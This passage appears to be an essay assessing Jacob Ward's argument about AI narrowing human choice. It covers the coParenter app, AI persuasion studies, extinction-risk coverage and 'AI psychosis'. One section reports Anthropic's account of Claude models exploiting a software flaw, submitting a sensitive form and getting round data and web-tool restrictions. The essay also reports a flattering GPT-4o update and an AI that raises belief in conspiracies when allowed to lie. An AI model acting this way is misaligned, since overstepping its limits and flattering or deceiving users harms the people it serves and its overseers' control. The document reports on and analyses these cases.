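The app drew on other parents' agreements. Its co-founder, Jonathan Verk, told Ward that the company had about 20,000 of them, on matters such as swapping days, and that there are only so many ways to ask for an extra day. When Yacqueline and her ex began texting about karate lessons, the software identified the type of negotiation and interrupted to suggest an informal agreement that thousands of other parents had used. They adapted it, and it worked. The app also warns users who type abusive messages. Yacqueline says she swears less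 now and expects to keep using it until her son is an adult.

Ward worries about that dependence. The app seems to do the slow, deliberate thinking, so the parents only have to follow its prompts. Their son may learn from them how to deal with difficult people, or he may learn that an app takes care of it. Ward writes that he doesn't know whether this is good or bad.

Nothing in Ward's account suggests that coParenter gains when the parents lose, so it is hard to find the profit motive in this case. He made the commercial claim more forcefully in a 2022 radio interview, KQED's *Jacob Ward on 'How Technology is Creating a World Without Choices'*, where he argued that the data used to predict people's behaviour mostly show "ancient instincts" such as tribalism and gut feelings, because targeting those is the most profitable way to use AI. That claim fits a social media feed, which earns money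 from attention, much better than an app for settling arguments.

A little arithmetic shows what the narrowing depends on. Suppose a share *s* of couples choose the most common arrangement, and the software suggests it to everyone. If a fraction *a* accept without thinking and the rest choose as before, the new share is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*.

If the share starts at 60 percent and 80 percent of couples accept automatically, it rises to 92 percent after one round and 98 percent after the next. If only 10 percent accept automatically, it rises to 64 percent after the first round. So the loop has a large effect only if people accept most suggestions without thinking and the software keeps suggesting what is common rather than what suits each family. We can't tell from Yacqueline's story how often either is true.

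### Where the argument appears in his reporting

KQED introduced its interview with Ward by describing machine learning systems that try to sort people into "statistical buckets" in areas such as loans, parole and job applications. Ward's interview with Michele Gilman in "The Power of A.I." showed that kind of sorting in public benefits.

Ward's argument combines two problems that need different remedies. Someone who loses her benefits to a faulty fraud score wasn't following her instincts, because nobody offered her a choice. If instinct plays a part, it is the instinct of the official, who may accept the score because checking it takes effort. A right to appeal helps someone an agency has wrongly accused, but not someone who can't stop scrolling.

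The Clearview story fits the argument only loosely. It involved a company with a product to sell, but the danger was that people could use it to identify strangers, which has little to do with habit. The story is closer to another concern Ward discussed with Priess (2022) on *The Chatter Podcast*, the ethics of working on algorithms without knowing how people will use them.

The NBC reports firmly credited to Ward in written records don't cover the cultural side of *The Loop*, such as music and films growing more alike. A slow loss of variety would have been difficult to film because it has no obvious victim to interview, unlike a wrongful accusation against a benefit recipient.

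### What Ward said about extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists, among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

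*Artificial Intelligence Leaders* (Torres, 2023) reports that Ward discussed it on *TODAY* the next morning. He described the fear of AI "slipping the bonds of human command" and added that everyone could agree that "being enslaved by robots is a bad thing". When the host, Craig Melvin, asked how this might happen, Ward replied, "The sci-fi movie is the Terminator scenario."

Torres quotes only a few sentences, in a sarcastic column, so Ward may have said more. Still, it was a poor answer to a good question. *The Terminator* is about a machine that sets out to destroy people. Researchers who worry about loss of control usually describe something less dramatic, which Ward could have explained on a morning show: people give a capable system a goal, it pursues the goal in a way they didn't intend, and it works around their attempts to stop it.

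The published summaries of Ward's 2019 talk and his KQED and Lawfare interviews don't mention extinction or loss of control. This is weak evidence of what he thought, since the KQED summary covers a conversation of nearly 52 minutes in one paragraph. The talk and both interviews also predate ChatGPT.

### Lester Holt's interview with Harris and Raskin

*Nightly News* had presented the danger much more starkly two months before the *TODAY* segment. On March 22, 2023, its anchor, Lester Holt, interviewed Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin. The two had founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design. *The Unregulated Dangers of A.I* (Hummel, 2023) gives the date of the broadcast, and *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a transcript.

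Harris put competition between companies first. He said ChatGPT's launch had been like a starting gun, because other companies believed they would lose to Microsoft if they didn't release their own systems. He said they could not move that fast and "also get it right". Raskin then cited a survey in which nearly half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. He asked Holt to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it thought there was a 10 percent chance it would crash and kill everyone. They discussed fakes and the next election only after that.

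The comparison makes the survey sound more precise than it was. Aircraft engineers have crash records and can test a wing until it breaks, whereas the researchers were guessing about systems nobody had built. A 10 percent guess from people who know the field is still a good reason for caution.

Holt also asked whether companies could police themselves, and Harris said, "It cannot work." Less than two months later, Eric Schmidt told Ward roughly the opposite. When Holt asked if someone could pull the plug, Harris replied that the technology was spreading into too many hands and that Google and Microsoft would be hard to switch off. Neither reason depends on an AI system resisting shutdown. Although the interview raised the risk of extinction with NBC's largest news audience, it was mostly about what companies do.

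Ward is therefore closer to Holt's guests than he first appears, because both blamed commercial pressure. Harris thought it would make companies release systems that nobody understood, while Ward thought it would make them exploit people's instincts. Their remedies differ accordingly. Harris wanted companies to reach an agreement like the treaty that banned above-ground nuclear tests. After leaving NBC, Ward said in The Creative Process' *How AI is Reshaping Reality, Creativity & Our Future* that he favours regulation based on psychological effects. He expects American courts to move away from the idea that everyone is solely responsible for their own behaviour, and he compares technology with cigarettes, alcohol and gambling.

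The Center for Humane Technology also complained that the media weren't showing what was at stake, and called AI homework cheating a small example of larger problems. *Nightly News* had run a segment on exams and cheating that January.

### How easily can AI steer people?

One objection to Ward is that people often benefit from the help and know it. Yacqueline had tried counselling, church and co-parenting classes before the app. She may never learn to negotiate with her ex unaided, but her son sees both parents, and many people would accept that trade.

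People also respond to reasons. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, even when researchers removed any instruction to persuade and had it supply facts and counterarguments. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The effect dropped sharply only when the AI had to argue without evidence. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people are led mainly by gut feeling.

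However, the same openness to evidence can be exploited. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When allowed to lie, the AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants rated the version promoting the conspiracy as more informative. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and just telling the AI to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

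The strongest evidence for AI's persuasive power comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI with human persuaders who had money at stake. In one, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policy issues and researched them in advance, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than they did. In another, people who had talked to an AI gave about 21p more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more.

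The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

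Whether this supports Ward depends on why making more claims persuades people. More claims may give people more chances to hear an argument they find convincing, and being persuaded that way would be fairly reasonable. Or people may treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one, which is the kind of mental shortcut Ward describes. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

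Evidence on personal targeting, which matters more to Ward's argument, is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one team that found messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a large study that found only small gains from personalisation.

Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, but outside a study most people can leave a conversation when they want.

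Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

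This counts against the idea that software can quietly lead people wherever a company wants. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the topic, but so would a real one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that no real-world evidence of AI persuasion matches the results in studies. Covert campaigns try to stay hidden, though, so some influence could have escaped notice. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that people may also be able to learn some resistance.

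Ward could fairly reply, though, that these experiments measure opinions, while his argument is mostly about habits and skills. A chatbot user could keep her views on tax policy but stop planning her own week or writing her own apologies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. The coParenter prompts don't fit either definition very well. The app makes one response easier than the others, but nobody is lying to Yacqueline or trying to change her mind.

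A better test of *The Loop* would randomly assign separated parents to use such an app or take lessons in negotiation, then remove the help after a few years and compare how the two groups coped. If the app's users did as well as the others, that would suggest they had not become dependent on it in the way Ward worries about.

### When nobody profits from the behaviour

Ward's emphasis on profit also leaves out harm that nobody wants, not even the company that built the system. In October 2026, Anthropic reported several examples involving its Claude models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade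 limits on its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

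The earlier incidents show how such behaviour can arise without malice. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was sometimes willing to take harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task. This is much closer to the mundane kind of loss of control than to the kind in *The Terminator*.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. The October cases meet only the first condition, because Anthropic found the behaviour and could cut off the access. They don't show that extinction is likely. But by 2026, AI systems were already working around human restrictions. This was no longer "a theoretical outcome down the road", and a reporter who looked only for someone profiting at the user's expense would have missed it.

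Commercial pressure can still make such failures more dangerous. Ward told The Creative Process that software companies are used to releasing a product early and fixing it as people use it, while a defect in a car does more damage with every car sold. An AI agent that tends to ignore restrictions would likewise do more damage as more people used it. Ward's focus on incentives helps explain why a company might release such an agent too soon, but why the agent ignores restrictions also needs investigation.

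### Did *The Loop* predict "AI psychosis"?

After Ward left NBC, Urgent Futures published a guest biography that credits his book *The Loop* with having "predicted the AI psychosis in which society is currently mired". "AI psychosis" is an informal name for delusions that develop or deepen during long conversations with a chatbot. The book came out in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so such a specific prediction would have been impressive.

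Ward did describe an incentive that may have contributed. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement quoted in Belshaw's *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"*. Before the reversal, one user showed how easily the model would endorse his statement that he had realised he was a prophet. A system that learns what pleases people in the moment and gives them more of it closely resembles Ward's loop. The American Psychiatric Association's *Psych News Special Report* also describes how mirroring, flattery and persistent memory can turn fragile ideas into fixed beliefs.

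Ward, however, expected large numbers of people to become more predictable and more alike, whereas a person with AI-fuelled delusions drifts away from everyone else, often into beliefs that nobody else holds. Such delusions also seem to be uncommon, so society as a whole is hardly "mired" in them. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre says in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* that they are rare and likelier in people with existing mental health problems, although they can occur in others who use chatbots for hours on end. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* discusses whether chatbots cause psychosis at all or mainly attract people who were already ill.

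Others have a better claim than Ward to having predicted that chatbots could cause delusions. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in a 2023 editorial that conversational AI could push vulnerable users into psychosis. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements into questions. He wrote in 1976 that even short exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", as McGill University quotes him. Ward deserves credit for seeing that companies would profit from systems that tell people what they want to hear, but Østergaard identified the specific illness and the people most at risk.
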